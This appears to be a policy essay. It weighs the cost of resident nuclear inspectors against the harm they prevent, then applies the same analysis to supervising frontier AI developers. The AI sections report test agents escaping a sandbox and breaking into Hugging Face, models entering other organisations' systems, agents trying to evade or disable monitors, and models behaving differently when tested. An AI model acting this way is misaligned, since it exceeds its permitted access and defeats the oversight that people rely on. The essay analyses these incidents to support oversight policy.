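Some inspection time achieves little. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) judged the cybersecurity inspections fundamentally sound but found redundant, time-consuming tasks. It also found that staff had not always recorded their hours accurately, so any cost estimate based on those hours is approximate.

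Plants also spend money answering inspectors. The estimate of $60 million a year for regulation at an average plant covers far more than this work. If plants spend one dollar on it for every dollar the NRC spends on inspection, the national total is $140 million a year, or $700 million if they spend five.

The forgone benefit is mainly electricity. A typical reactor loses about $1 million of sales for each day it is shut down. If inspectors caused one unnecessary day of shutdown per reactor every five years, the industry would lose about $20 million a year. At a day and a half per reactor every year, it would lose about $150 million. With these losses included, inspection costs roughly $0.3 billion a year on the low assumptions and $1 billion on the high ones.

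Inspectors could also make a plant less safe. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, argued in the 1980s that each added safety device interacts with the rest of the plant and can create new dangers. This is mainly an objection to new equipment, but an inspector who insists on an unwise repair could do similar harm. Nobody has a good estimate of how often that happens, and the figures above don't include it.

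### What inspectors catch

There is very little evidence on r. Every American plant has had resident inspectors for decades, so researchers have no similar plants without inspectors to compare them with.

In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections. A plant with few recorded violations may be careful, or its inspector may be bad at finding them. Feinstein tried to separate these explanations with statistical models that allowed for missed violations and differences in skill between inspectors. He also examined whether undetected violations were related to abnormal events at the plants. Such a relationship would support the idea that finding violations prevents accidents, but it would not be enough to estimate how many accidents would happen without inspectors.

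Inspectors' judgements continued to vary. In 2013 the GAO reported that the NRC relied on its staff's professional judgement and urged it to find out why its regional offices differed in the problems they identified. The NRC gave its inspectors new guidance and training in 2015, and the gap between regions narrowed. The number of findings is therefore a poor measure of safety. Inspectors found 12,170 violations between 1981 and 1986, according to the GAO, but the count doesn't show how many would have led to an accident.

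A finding may still be worth more than the repair it leads to. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the NRC, points out that an inspector finds a fault only after the plant's own procedures, tests and audits have all missed it. Inspectors check a small sample of the work at a plant, so one such fault suggests others. If the plant then improves its own checks, it may find faults in work that no inspector checked.

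The NRC's staff reviewed ten years of inspections of how plants find and fix their own problems. Of 972 findings, only 12 were more serious than the lowest grade. Resident and regional inspectors found all 12 during routine work or yearly follow-ups, not during the team inspections held every two years. This supports Bennett's case for continuous supervision, but 12 is a small number, and inspectors visiting from regional offices made some of those findings.

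Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) material on near misses in 2012, however, gives some reason to doubt that supervision catches long-standing faults. Many of the incidents involved faults in design or operation that had existed for years, sometimes decades. The plants' own checks had missed them, and the group asked the NRC to examine whether its routine inspections should have caught them. A resident inspector who sees the same pump every day may readily notice a new leak but miss that the pump was always too small.

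A study of ownership gives indirect evidence. When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies selling power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety did not get worse under the new owners, as some people had feared it would, and improved on some measures. One possible reason is that an owner who loses $1 million a day during a shutdown wants to avoid faults. That would lower H and leave inspectors less to prevent. But the plants had resident inspectors before and after the sales, so we can't tell whether the owners would have behaved as well without them.

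#### The hole at Davis-Besse

The best-known failure of resident inspection happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked for years through cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel. In March 2002 workers found that the acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water.

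Warning signs had included rust and boric acid that kept clogging air filters inside the containment. The resident inspectors knew about acid deposits but did not understand how serious they were. In a 2004 report, the GAO concluded that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion. The NRC had rated the plant as performing well.

Workers found the hole because cracks at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, had prompted the NRC to act. In 2001 it asked owners of similar reactors how they were checking for such cracks. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the cost to the owner had strongly influenced this decision. In this case a one-off request to many plants worked better than inspectors on site, and it would have worked sooner if the agency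 had been stricter.

The NRC later estimated that the corrosion had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage. Under the low assumptions about releases, a core melt costs $26 billion on average, so the hole added about $156 million of expected harm, enough to pay for every resident inspector in the country for nearly three years. Even if residents missed most such problems, they would therefore be worth their pay if they caught a comparable one every few years that nobody else would have found, but nobody knows whether they do.

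### How the NRC weighs costs

Under its backfit rule, which dates in its present form from the 1980s, the NRC can generally order a change at an existing plant only if the change would substantially improve safety and the improvement justifies the cost. The rule makes exceptions for changes needed to ensure adequate protection of the public or to bring a plant into line with existing requirements.

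Inspectors mostly enforce existing requirements, so nobody has to weigh the cost of each demand. An owner can object that an inspector's new interpretation of an old rule is a backfit. NRC staff cite the 2017 changes to the backfit process as one reason the number of minor findings shifted.

Since 2022, the NRC has valued an avoided dose at $5,200 per person-rem (one rem received by one person), up from $2,000. It calculated this figure by multiplying a $9 million value of a statistical life by an estimated 5.8 cancer deaths per 10,000 person-rem. Even at the higher value, the filters that the NRC rejected after Fukushima would have cost nearly nine times their benefit.

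The calculation uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Suppose an accident gives a million people 0.1 rem each, about a third of what an average American receives from natural sources in a year. The model predicts 58 deaths, which the NRC would value at about $520 million. If doses that small are harmless, both figures should be zero.

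A 2023 study of more than 300,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States supports the model. Deaths from cancer rose with workers' total dose, even when the researchers looked only at low doses. Sceptics reply that smoking and other habits could hide or imitate such a small effect. They also point to a coastal area of Kerala, India, where natural radiation is high and researchers have found no clear excess of cancer. The body can repair some damage to its cells, so a given dose may do less harm spread over years than all at once.

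The dispute affects routine regulation more than H. A rule that makes a plant reduce workers' doses from low to very low may have no benefit if the sceptics are right. A large accident would still destroy the plant, and some people nearby could receive high doses. Japan's long-term goal was to reduce the extra dose to 0.1 rem a year, and a looser goal would have made decontamination cheaper. But decontamination and soil storage account for only about a quarter of the official total cost of Fukushima. Halving their cost would lower that total by 13 per cent, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how often cores melt.

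The NRC did not use this method to decide how much inspection to do. Its staff wrote in 2026 that they could not produce an exact correlation between plants' performance and the hours of inspection needed. They listed advantages and disadvantages instead, although a break-even calculation would have been possible.

### The reforms since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which criticised the NRC for protecting Americans from remote risks without enough regard for the drawbacks of having less nuclear power. The order told the agency to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and to reduce unnecessary burdens in its oversight of reactors. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that the order also called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12. More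 than two dozen new rules are to follow.

Most of these concern licensing and design. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) describes a new licensing route for advanced reactors, which took effect in April 2026, and a proposed one for very small reactors. In September the agency proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight regulations, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. The agency has also capped what it charges for some reviews. If these changes shorten construction, they could save far more than cuts to inspection, but the savings would not depend on whether a plant had resident inspectors.

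#### Fewer hours, the same residents

The changes to inspection also carry out the ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 with support from both parties. In February 2026 the staff proposed to cut the standard yearly inspection programme by 38 per cent. The table gives the inspection hours at a typical plant with two reactors.

| Area of inspection | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
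|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Performance data, problem-fixing and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The commissioners approved the changes in March and cut engineering inspections further than the staff had proposed. The staff wanted a 175-hour inspection every year, but the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) made it once every three years. That averages about 58 hours a year, according to the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. The commissioners kept the team inspection of how plants fix problems, which the staff had wanted to merge into other work, but made it smaller and less frequent. In April they approved the security changes. The final range for security was 149 to 170 hours, according to the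 American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

The staff assumed that every existing plant would keep at least two resident inspectors. Residents will do less routine work and will help with engineering, security and emergency inspections that regional specialists used to do. The reform therefore makes inspection more continuous, although it reduces the total amount of inspection. The NRC is still deciding whether new reactor designs need residents at all, since residents would have less harm to prevent at a small reactor that could release little radiation.

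The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, supports the cuts. Its *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* says each plant will still get more than 1,200 hours of inspection a year, and more where performance is poor. It calls the United States unique in requiring at least two full-time resident inspectors at every plant, though Canada's regulator also keeps permanent staff at its power plants. The NRC argues that some areas of inspection took many hours and produced very few findings or safety benefits. Speakers at a May 2026 hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) praised the savings in staff and money.

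Supporters can also take some encouragement from how past warnings turned out. In a 2000 GAO survey, 60 per cent of the NRC staff who responded predicted that the agency's new approach, which focused on the most probable causes of accidents, would reduce safety margins. Accident precursors have since become much rarer.

But the case for the cuts is partly circular, since frequent inspection may be one reason for the good record. The number of findings also depends on how hard inspectors look. It fell to a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again afterwards. An area with few findings may be safe, or inspectors may be looking in the wrong place. One of the smaller cuts reduces the hours for checking boric acid corrosion, which resident inspectors failed to recognise at Davis-Besse.

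The staff themselves warned that without large team inspections, inspectors may miss hidden faults and take longer to spot early signs of decline. This is a serious concern because resident inspectors seem weakest at finding old design faults, which specialist teams are meant to find.

In the CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never* (Nilsen, 2026), an NRC employee says inspectors have made significant safety findings that the plants had missed. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chairwoman, cites Fukushima as an example of what happens when a regulator leaves a company to inspect itself. Her comparison is a stronger argument against ending inspection than against a 38 per cent cut that keeps the resident inspectors.

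Another change will make the results harder to judge. The NRC will no longer formally document many minor problems that have had no actual effect, although plants must still correct them, so the number of findings will probably fall even if safety doesn't improve. The official who signed for the Midwestern region, which includes Davis-Besse, did not concur with the staff's paper. The agency plans to review the reforms by December 2028 and could restore inspections if safety declines significantly. But it will have to rely on measures such as precursors and sudden shutdowns, which take years to show a trend.

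The loss of experienced staff may matter more than the change in hours. In the first nine months of the 2026 financial year, 357 people left the NRC and 72 joined. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. If inspectors need years to learn to recognise a problem like the one at Davis-Besse, r could fall even at plants where hours stay the same.

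The direct saving is small. At $337 an hour, cutting 773 hours saves about $260,000 per plant, or $14 million a year across the country. If the plants themselves save as much again, the total is $28 million. On the middle estimate of harm, the cuts are worthwhile unless they raise the danger by more than 10 per cent. On the high estimate, a 1 per cent increase would cancel the saving.

#### Britain's review

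Britain has had a similar argument about the cost of regulation. A government taskforce led by John Fingleton, an economist and former competition regulator, reported in November 2025 that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power. It blamed overlapping regulators and excessive caution, and made 47 recommendations, including creating a single commission to take final decisions. One of its examples was the Hinkley Point C plant in Somerset, where measures to protect fish cost about £700 million.

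Supporters think the money spent this way could have built more low-carbon power. Environmental groups objected that the proposals would weaken wildlife protection, and disputed how much of the high cost came from regulation. The review focused mainly on approvals, planning and design, so it offers little evidence that routine inspection costs too much.

### A sum for inspection alone

The break-even calculation has to start from h, because that is what the estimates of harm measure. If supervision costs X a year in total, the harm it prevents, rh/(1 − r), is at least X when

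r ≥ X / (X + h)

Resident inspectors cost the NRC $54 million a year. If plants spend the same amount on them, the total is about $0.1 billion. The first column of percentages compares the present system with one in which inspectors only visit. The other two columns compare the present system with no NRC inspection at all.

| Harm that remains each year | Residents alone ($0.1 billion) | All inspection, low cost ($0.3 billion) | All inspection, high cost ($1 billion) |
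|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 67% | 86% | 95% |
| $285 million | 26% | 51% | 78% |
| $3 billion | 3% | 9% | 25% |

If plants instead spend five dollars for every dollar the regulator spends, the resident inspectors alone cost about $0.3 billion, and the middle column of percentages applies to them.

On the low estimate of harm, resident inspectors would have to prevent two-thirds of it to justify their cost. This is hard to believe, given how much also depends on a plant's design, its owner and regional inspectors. On the high estimate they need to prevent only 3 per cent, which remains plausible even after Davis-Besse. On the middle estimate the case is close. Their cost is justified only if, without them, the country would have a core melt about every 156 years on average, instead of every 210 with them.

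Resident inspectors may also save money by preventing expensive faults that would not have caused a meltdown. Corrosion at Davis-Besse kept the plant shut for two years and cost its owner about $600 million. Preventing one such loss every six years would cover the inspectors' cost of $0.1 billion a year, even if they prevented no accidents. But the owner already has a strong reason to prevent these losses, so the inspectors' benefit includes only those the owner would have missed.

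## Whether supervision would repay its cost in AI development

Bennett assumes that the risks from AI are at least of the same order as those from banking and nuclear power. Estimates of expected harm in those two industries are based on at least some actual bank failures and reactor meltdowns. AI has caused nothing comparable, so an estimate of H has to come mostly from forecasts.

### The damage so far

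The best-known AI accident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent found an unknown flaw in the test environment and used it to reach the internet. Agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers, apparently looking for help with the test. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions but found no effect on its customers' other models, datasets or software packages.

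The main cost was probably the time people spent investigating the break-in and repairing the systems. Even at a generous estimate of $100 million, the accident was small compared with the $20 billion failure of Silicon Valley Bank.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, about one for every 47,000 runs. Configuration mistakes had left the tests connected to the internet, and the models got in through weak passwords and unprotected entry points. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation that OpenAI can contest in court. If all 80 incidents happened in one year and cost $1 million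 to $10 million each, the total would be $80 million to $800 million.

These incidents resemble the precursors that the NRC counts at nuclear plants, because in each case a safeguard failed but no disaster followed. Engineers can estimate how close a nuclear precursor came to damaging the core, but nobody can yet estimate how close an AI agent's escape from a test came to causing a disaster. We therefore know that companies can lose control of their models, but not how likely a much worse outcome is.

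### Forecasts of a catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance and the median superforecaster about 2 per cent. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 per cent and about 0.4 per cent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged.

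Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. When the question asked only about extinction because humans could not control AI, the median was 10 per cent, even though the first question already covered that outcome. The researchers clearly don't hold these probabilities very firmly.

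The tournament's forecasts still allow a rough estimate of H. Spread evenly over 78 years, the superforecasters' probability of catastrophe is about 1 in 3,700 a year and the experts' is about 1 in 650. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of Americans, or 34 million people, would do $340 trillion of harm at $10 million a life. The table shows the resulting expected harm per year for the United States alone.

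| Source of harm | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| American nuclear plants, with inspectors | $0.05 billion to $3 billion |
| Eight largest American banks | $15 billion to $180 billion |
| Known AI incidents, at guessed costs | $0.08 billion to $0.8 billion |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters' median | $93 billion |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts' median | $520 billion |

Bennett's assumption holds if even the more sceptical forecasters are roughly right. If we count only accidents that have happened, AI is well below banking and within the range for nuclear power. The two groups' forecasts differ about sixfold, but the lower one is still more than a hundred times the highest figure for known incidents.

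The forecasts are old and cover developers everywhere, including many that no American official could supervise. Most forecasters probably also expected the danger to grow over time, so spreading the risk evenly over the years may overstate the risk they saw in the first few.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more basic objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can predict car crashes from past crashes, and an astronomer can predict an asteroid's path from physics, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe has neither past cases nor an accepted theory. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is also weak evidence of skill at estimating very small probabilities. This is a strong argument against treating $93 billion as a measurement, and equally against being confident that the true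 figure is close to zero.

### What reducing the risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones values a life at $10 million. Removing a 1 per cent chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. If the danger would come at some point in the next twenty years, people should be willing to give up roughly 5 per cent of output a year to remove it.

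Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Allowing that money may remove only part of the risk, he concludes that a country could justify spending at least 1 per cent of output a year. This figure gives no weight to future generations.

For the United States, 1 per cent of output is about $300 billion a year, which would pay for almost any number of supervisors. But Jones estimates the value of safety, however it is achieved. If supervisors don't make AI safer, his result doesn't justify hiring them, and the money would do more good if spent on research into how to control AI systems.

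### What the supervisors would cost

Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects frontier AI regulation to focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because few others can afford the chips and electricity.

Suppose the United States supervised five AI companies with a team of 50 at each. That is more than the Federal Reserve's dedicated team at one of the largest banks, but fewer than the 100 or so officials who may work on such a bank in total. At $400,000 per person for pay and overheads, the five teams would cost $100 million a year. This assumes a higher cost per person than the perhaps $300,000 for a bank examiner, because an AI regulator would have to compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world.

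The budgets of existing bodies suggest that $100 million is about the right size. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but cannot order a company to change one, has had about £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. The European Union has spent less on staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers over AI developers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even at $400,000 each, which is probably more than European officials cost, they would cost about $14 million a year.

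Private spending may soon be higher. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined spending would average at least $400 million a year, four times the cost of the five teams.

Finding 250 qualified people could be harder than paying them. Wills thinks governments can partly make up for lower pay by offering talented people a chance to serve the public and make important decisions. That might work for a few dozen people, but it is less certain to work for 250, seven times the number in the European unit.

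Companies would also have to pay staff to answer the teams' questions. Belfield expects complying with frontier regulation to cost a small fraction of what it costs to develop a model. If each official kept ten employees busy, the same guess as for the largest banks, the companies would need 2,500 people for this work. At $400,000 each, they would cost $1 billion a year.

### Why the answer depends on delay

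An accident could cost $1 trillion, which is far less than a banking crisis might. Five teams costing $100 million a year in total would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of such an accident by 0.01 percentage points. If that chance were 0.5% without them, they would need to prevent only one accident in fifty.

That leaves out the benefit society loses when supervision delays a release. Suppose each company releases one important model a year, and each new model is worth $20 billion a year more to society than the one it replaces. If supervisors delay every release by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, society loses $2 billion per company and $10 billion in total. To justify the total cost, the teams then have to lower the yearly chance of the accident by about 1 percentage point. Even perfect supervisors could not do that if the chance was below 1 per cent to begin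 with.

| Costs included | Total per year | Required cut in the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Five teams | $0.1 billion | 0.01 points |
| Five teams at double the pay | $0.2 billion | 0.02 points |
| Teams and compliance | $1.1 billion | 0.11 points |
| Teams, compliance and a week's delay | $3.0 billion | 0.3 points |
| Teams, compliance and five weeks' delay | $11.1 billion | 1.1 points |

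On these assumptions, doubling every supervisor's pay costs society as much as delaying the five models by about nine hours. A government that saved money by hiring fewer or weaker officials could easily lose more than it saved, because overworked officials take longer to answer.

The loss would be greater if each five-week delay also pushed back every later model, because the companies would be a year behind after ten years. Users would then spend the whole tenth year with the previous generation of models, at a cost of $100 billion.

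How much harm the teams would have to prevent depends on which estimate of H we use.

| Basis for expected harm | Expected harm per year | Break-even reduction with no delay | Break-even reduction with five weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 incidents at $10 million each | $0.8 billion | over 100% | over 100% |
| $1 trillion accident, 1 in 200 a year | $5 billion | 22% | over 100% |
| Superforecasters' median | $93 billion | 1.2% | 12% |
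| AI experts' median | $520 billion | 0.2% | 2% |

Incidents like those of 2026 cannot justify the teams, even if supervision causes no delays. A moderate chance of a trillion-dollar accident might justify them if the teams work quickly. Slow teams are justified only if the forecasts of mass death are close to right.

A government could limit the delay, for example by giving officials a week to review a release, which would then go ahead unless they objected. Unlike an agency that approves products, a standing team can also study a model during training instead of starting when the company asks to release it. If the next-best alternative were a five-week approval process, a standing team that took one week would save society about $8 billion a year.

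### The oversight that already exists

Several arrangements already cover some of this ground and belong in the next-best regime.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

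So far the office has worked mainly by letter. According to ECO, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November 2026 that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions because the Commission lacked an overall picture. The companies had reported incidents, she said, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. In December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, though it might wait until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

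Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers what happened. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped and affected the European market. On that reading, officials could not use the Act to check how securely a company confined an unreleased model until the model had escaped.

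In the United States, Illinois will require yearly audits of large AI developers starting in 2028. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models, keep an internal team that checks the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have independent board members review the results.

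On 3 December the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord has no enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

#### Evaluators inside the companies

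The closest thing AI has to a resident inspector is a private arrangement. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models.

Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it hides. Other evaluators have less access and independence. SecureBio, for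 example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he considers the arrangement a pilot. Another is that METR can only publish, whereas a bank examiner can start a process that ends in a fine.

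OpenAI's arrangements are shorter and narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

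Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the terms fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does include protocols for conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, two standard protections against capture.

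| Arrangement | Dedicated to one company? | Continuous? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | No | Partly, through reports and requests |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Only during an audit | No, once a year |
| White House accord | The internal team is | The internal monitoring is, but outside audits need not be |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | Yes, on set questions | For weeks or months |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, six people | Yes |

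METR's team at Anthropic is dedicated and continuous, but it isn't supervision, because its members are not officials and cannot order the company to do anything. The EU has official powers but does not have a team at each company. If voluntary evaluators stay and do their job well, an official team would add less. But the companies choose their own evaluators and no law requires them to keep doing so, so a cautious analyst would not assume the arrangements will survive a serious dispute.

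### How much a team could prevent

Supervisors would have to rely partly on tests that the companies consider inadequate. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic published research in November 2026 arguing that single-question tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. Because there is no agreed measure of safety, supervisors could approve a dangerous model in good faith.

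But some of the danger has little to do with how well anyone can measure the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing only the final version before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it uses a model. Officials can check that by reading logs and asking staff, even if they can't say how safe the model is. Wills adds that supervisors could learn about models a company uses only internally, and could pass good safety practices from one developer to another.

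Officials might have caught some of the problems behind the 2026 incidents. Anthropic's test environments had an internet connection they weren't supposed to have. A competent inspector who tried to connect from inside one would have found it, so even yearly inspections might have caught the mistake, unless it was recent. The flaw that OpenAI's agent exploited was unknown, so a permanent team would probably have missed it. But the team might have asked how soon the company would notice an escape, and insisted on better alarms.

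People cannot watch agents in real time. At one action a minute, an official would need about seven working weeks to read the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face break-in. Fifty officials could do it in about six hours, but only if they knew which actions to read. Virkkunen said that companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

A team would therefore depend on software to find what matters, and that software is not yet reliable. Three outside researchers who investigated the break-in had six days at OpenAI in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, admitted that they lacked good methods for overseeing many agents working together, and a permanent team would lack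 them too, although it would have more time.

A team would have to achieve most of its effect by improving the company's own defences before an accident. OpenAI has described testing its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them. Officials could watch these tests and demand repairs when the monitors failed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't influence decisions about development. An official who can delay a training run is better placed to influence those decisions than a private evaluator.

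#### Developers out of reach

The teams also do not reduce the risk from developers they cannot supervise, such as foreign companies and people who modify freely downloadable models. Suppose the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident is 1 per cent, with 0.6 percentage points from the five supervised companies and 0.4 from everyone else. If the teams prevent a fifth of the accidents at the five companies, they lower the total chance by 0.12 percentage points. This reduction is worth $1.2 billion a year, slightly more than the $1.1 billion cost of staff and compliance.

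Strict supervision might also push researchers and customers toward unsupervised developers. If that raised the danger from those developers by a tenth, the net reduction in danger would be only 0.08 points, worth $0.8 billion, which is less than the teams would cost.

Governments could narrow this gap by controlling chips. Wills would prohibit companies from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. Belfield would let only companies that accept oversight accumulate the most advanced chips. He also suggests an international agreement that would bar states without an approved system of regulation from importing them. He acknowledges that his proposals would matter less if better methods let developers train powerful models with far fewer chips. They also wouldn't help once someone had stolen or published a dangerous model.

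### The sceptics' case

Sceptics object to paying a definite cost to prevent a harm that may never happen. Wills replies that officials can gather information before anyone imposes strict rules. That reply is convincing if the supervisory team mostly observes, but much weaker if it often delays products, because the delays cost billions whether or not the danger is real.

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is to make society more resilient, for example through better computer security. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for people to adapt. Stronger defences at Hugging Face would work against any intruder, including one from a developer that no American official supervises. Such measures belong in the next-best regime, and they lower H for everyone. They would help less against an accident that spread faster than people could respond.

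The courts may be enough for accidents on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, because the victim knows who caused the damage and OpenAI can afford to pay for it. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal group that President Trump created in October 2026, is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts. But no company could pay for a $1 trillion accident, so liability does little to weaken the case for supervision.

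The cost of lost innovation could be far larger than $10 billion. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones imagines AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. Over forty years, incomes would rise about 55-fold, and the chance of extinction would be about one in three. Jones finds that people would accept that gamble if doubling their income halved the value they placed on an extra dollar. If that value fell somewhat faster, they would accept a risk of a few per cent at most. So even someone who agrees with the experts about the danger might reject long delays, depending on how much she values becoming much richer. Jones also finds that people should accept more risk if AI would help them live longer, since delay would then mean lost years of life as well as lost income.

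Accidents can delay innovation too. A trillion-dollar disaster would probably lead governments to halt much AI development, as Chernobyl slowed the building of reactors in some countries. If the halt delayed progress at the five companies by a year, it would add $100 billion to the cost of the accident. AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing down.

Another objection is that supervision protects established companies. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create a "moat" against competitors. In the example above, supervision costs $220 million a year for each company, including its team. That is about 1% of the budget of a company that spends $20 billion a year, but more than a fifth for one that spends $1 billion. ARI's proposed law would cover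 companies that had spent as little as $100 million on training in the past year, if they also used enough computing power. Supervising the smallest of these with a full team would cost more than twice what the company spent on training.

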